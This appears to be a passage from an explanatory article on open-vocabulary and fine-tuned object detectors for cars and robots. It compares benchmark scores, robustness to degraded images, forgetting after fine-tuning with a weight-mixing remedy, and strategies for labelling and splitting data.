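| Class | Trained on clear Cityscapes | Grounding DINO, zero-shot |
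|---|---|---|
| Person | 38.9 | 33.4 |
| Rider | 39.3 | 16.7 |
| Bicycle | 36.8 | 42.2 |
| Car | 46.5 | 49.7 |
| Bus | 34.2 | 46.5 |
| Truck | 15.1 | 32.8 |
| Mean of all eight classes | 29.6 | 34.3 |

Grounding DINO scored higher on average but lower on people and riders, the classes a car most needs to detect. The labels may explain part of the gap for riders, since a cyclist also fits the word "person". Grounding DINO also had a stronger backbone, so pretraining does not explain all of its advantage on vehicles. The researchers then combined its general knowledge with that of a detector trained on street images, and reached a score of 52.9 with the same backbone.

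More pretraining data does not seem to protect these detectors from poor image quality. *Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2026) tested six families of open-vocabulary detectors on COCO images degraded with pixelation, motion blur and simulated air turbulence. Larger models tended to keep more of their scores (correlations of 0.66 to 0.78), but the amount of pretraining data was only weakly related to the share kept (0.22 to 0.42). With the same training, the GLEE detector kept 52% of its score on pixelated images when it used a small ResNet backbone and 85% when it used a large transformer.

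Faster models lost more on the pixelated images, where YOLO-World kept only 14 to 27% of its score. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) lists YOLO-World's speed as 52 images a second, compared with about 3 for Grounding DINO. A developer who needs a fast detector therefore cannot assume that it is as robust as the large ones.

Training on images from the place where a detector will be used still brings large gains. *Unleashing the Capabilities of Large Vision-Language Models for Intelligent Perception* (2026) reports tests of open-vocabulary detectors on roadside infrastructure in Wuhan, China. Fine-tuning on local images raised the mAP at an IoU of 0.5 from 28.9 to 83.1 for MM-Grounding DINO, and from 22.9 to 69.1 for YOLO-World. Antonazzi and colleagues also tried two zero-shot detectors on their robot's images, with the prompts "open door" and "closed door".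 The detectors often marked the same door as both, with similar confidence, so the team did not use them.

Zero-shot scores also depend on the prompt. According to *Roboflow100-VL* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL's developers tested the model by naming only the objects present in each image. A car has no list of what is in view, so it has to search for every class in every frame, which creates more chances for false alarms.

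### What fine-tuning makes a detector forget

Antonazzi and colleagues replaced COCO's 80 classes with two, open and closed doors, so their robot would need a second detector to label people. Fine-tuning can also weaken a detector's ability to draw any box around other objects. *Losing the name before the box* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss after fine-tuning on collections of 247 images, about three quarters of them used for training.

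They used 21,861 objects from COCO photographs, none of which belonged to the new classes. An object counted as covered if any of the detector's top 300 candidate boxes overlapped it with an IoU of at least 0.5, whatever the label. The table gives the share of objects covered before and after fine-tuning on each of two collections with 22 classes.

| Detector | Before | After, tabletop objects | After, second collection |
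|---|---|---|---|
| RF-DETR | 98.5% | 97.2% | 92.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 95.1% | 85.1% | 78.7% |
| YOLOX | 92.1% | 82.3% | 74.1% |
| OWLv2 | 98.0% | 78.0% | not reported |

OWLv2 is an open-vocabulary detector, so the researchers could still prompt it with the names of the old classes. Its AP on those classes fell from 55.6 to 7.2, a far larger drop than in its coverage. It still put boxes on most of the objects but could no longer classify them reliably. A vehicle could brake for an unclassified obstacle, as Uber's car should have done in Tempe, but only if its software uses unclassified boxes. The software would also need a way to reject most of the 300 candidate boxes per image, many of which are on background.

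An ordinary test cannot measure this loss, because its images are labeled only for the new classes. Bui and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned YOLOX detectors that differed in how many layers they had retrained. The detector that was more accurate on the new classes had better coverage of other objects in only 12 to 21% of the pairs, so choosing the more accurate one would usually have meant losing more of that coverage.

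Their remedy needs no further training. It mixes part of the original network back into the fine-tuned one:

new weights = 0.75 × fine-tuned weights + 0.25 × original weights

The same mixture applies to the stored averages the network uses to normalise its features. The mixture improved coverage in every combination of detector and collection the researchers tried, and lowered accuracy on the new classes by at most 2.5 points. A developer can check the result by running the detector once more on a public dataset such as COCO.

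### Choosing which images to label

When a robot stays in one place, images from that place give the most improvement per hour of labelling. The robot encounters the same doors every day, and half an hour of work covers many of them. A car encounters different people on every trip, so images from one street help its detector adapt to the camera, the buildings and the light, but not to new pedestrians. For cars, the number of different people and scenes matters more than the number of frames.

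Labelling such varied images takes a lot of time. The door images contain about two doors each, so labelling 80 of them in half an hour takes roughly 10 seconds per box. At that rate, the 201,000 pedestrians in EuroCity Persons would take almost 600 hours, and probably longer, because annotators cannot copy boxes between images of unrelated streets. Developers can save some of this time by labelling fewer frames from each drive, since consecutive frames add little variety, as Caltech's 42,782 images show.

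Holding back whole buildings, streets or dates for testing avoids the inflated scores of a random split, but which to hold back depends on how the detector will be used. A robot that will stay in one office needs test images taken there at a later date, including at night and during busy hours, while a car needs test images from cities that contributed no training images.
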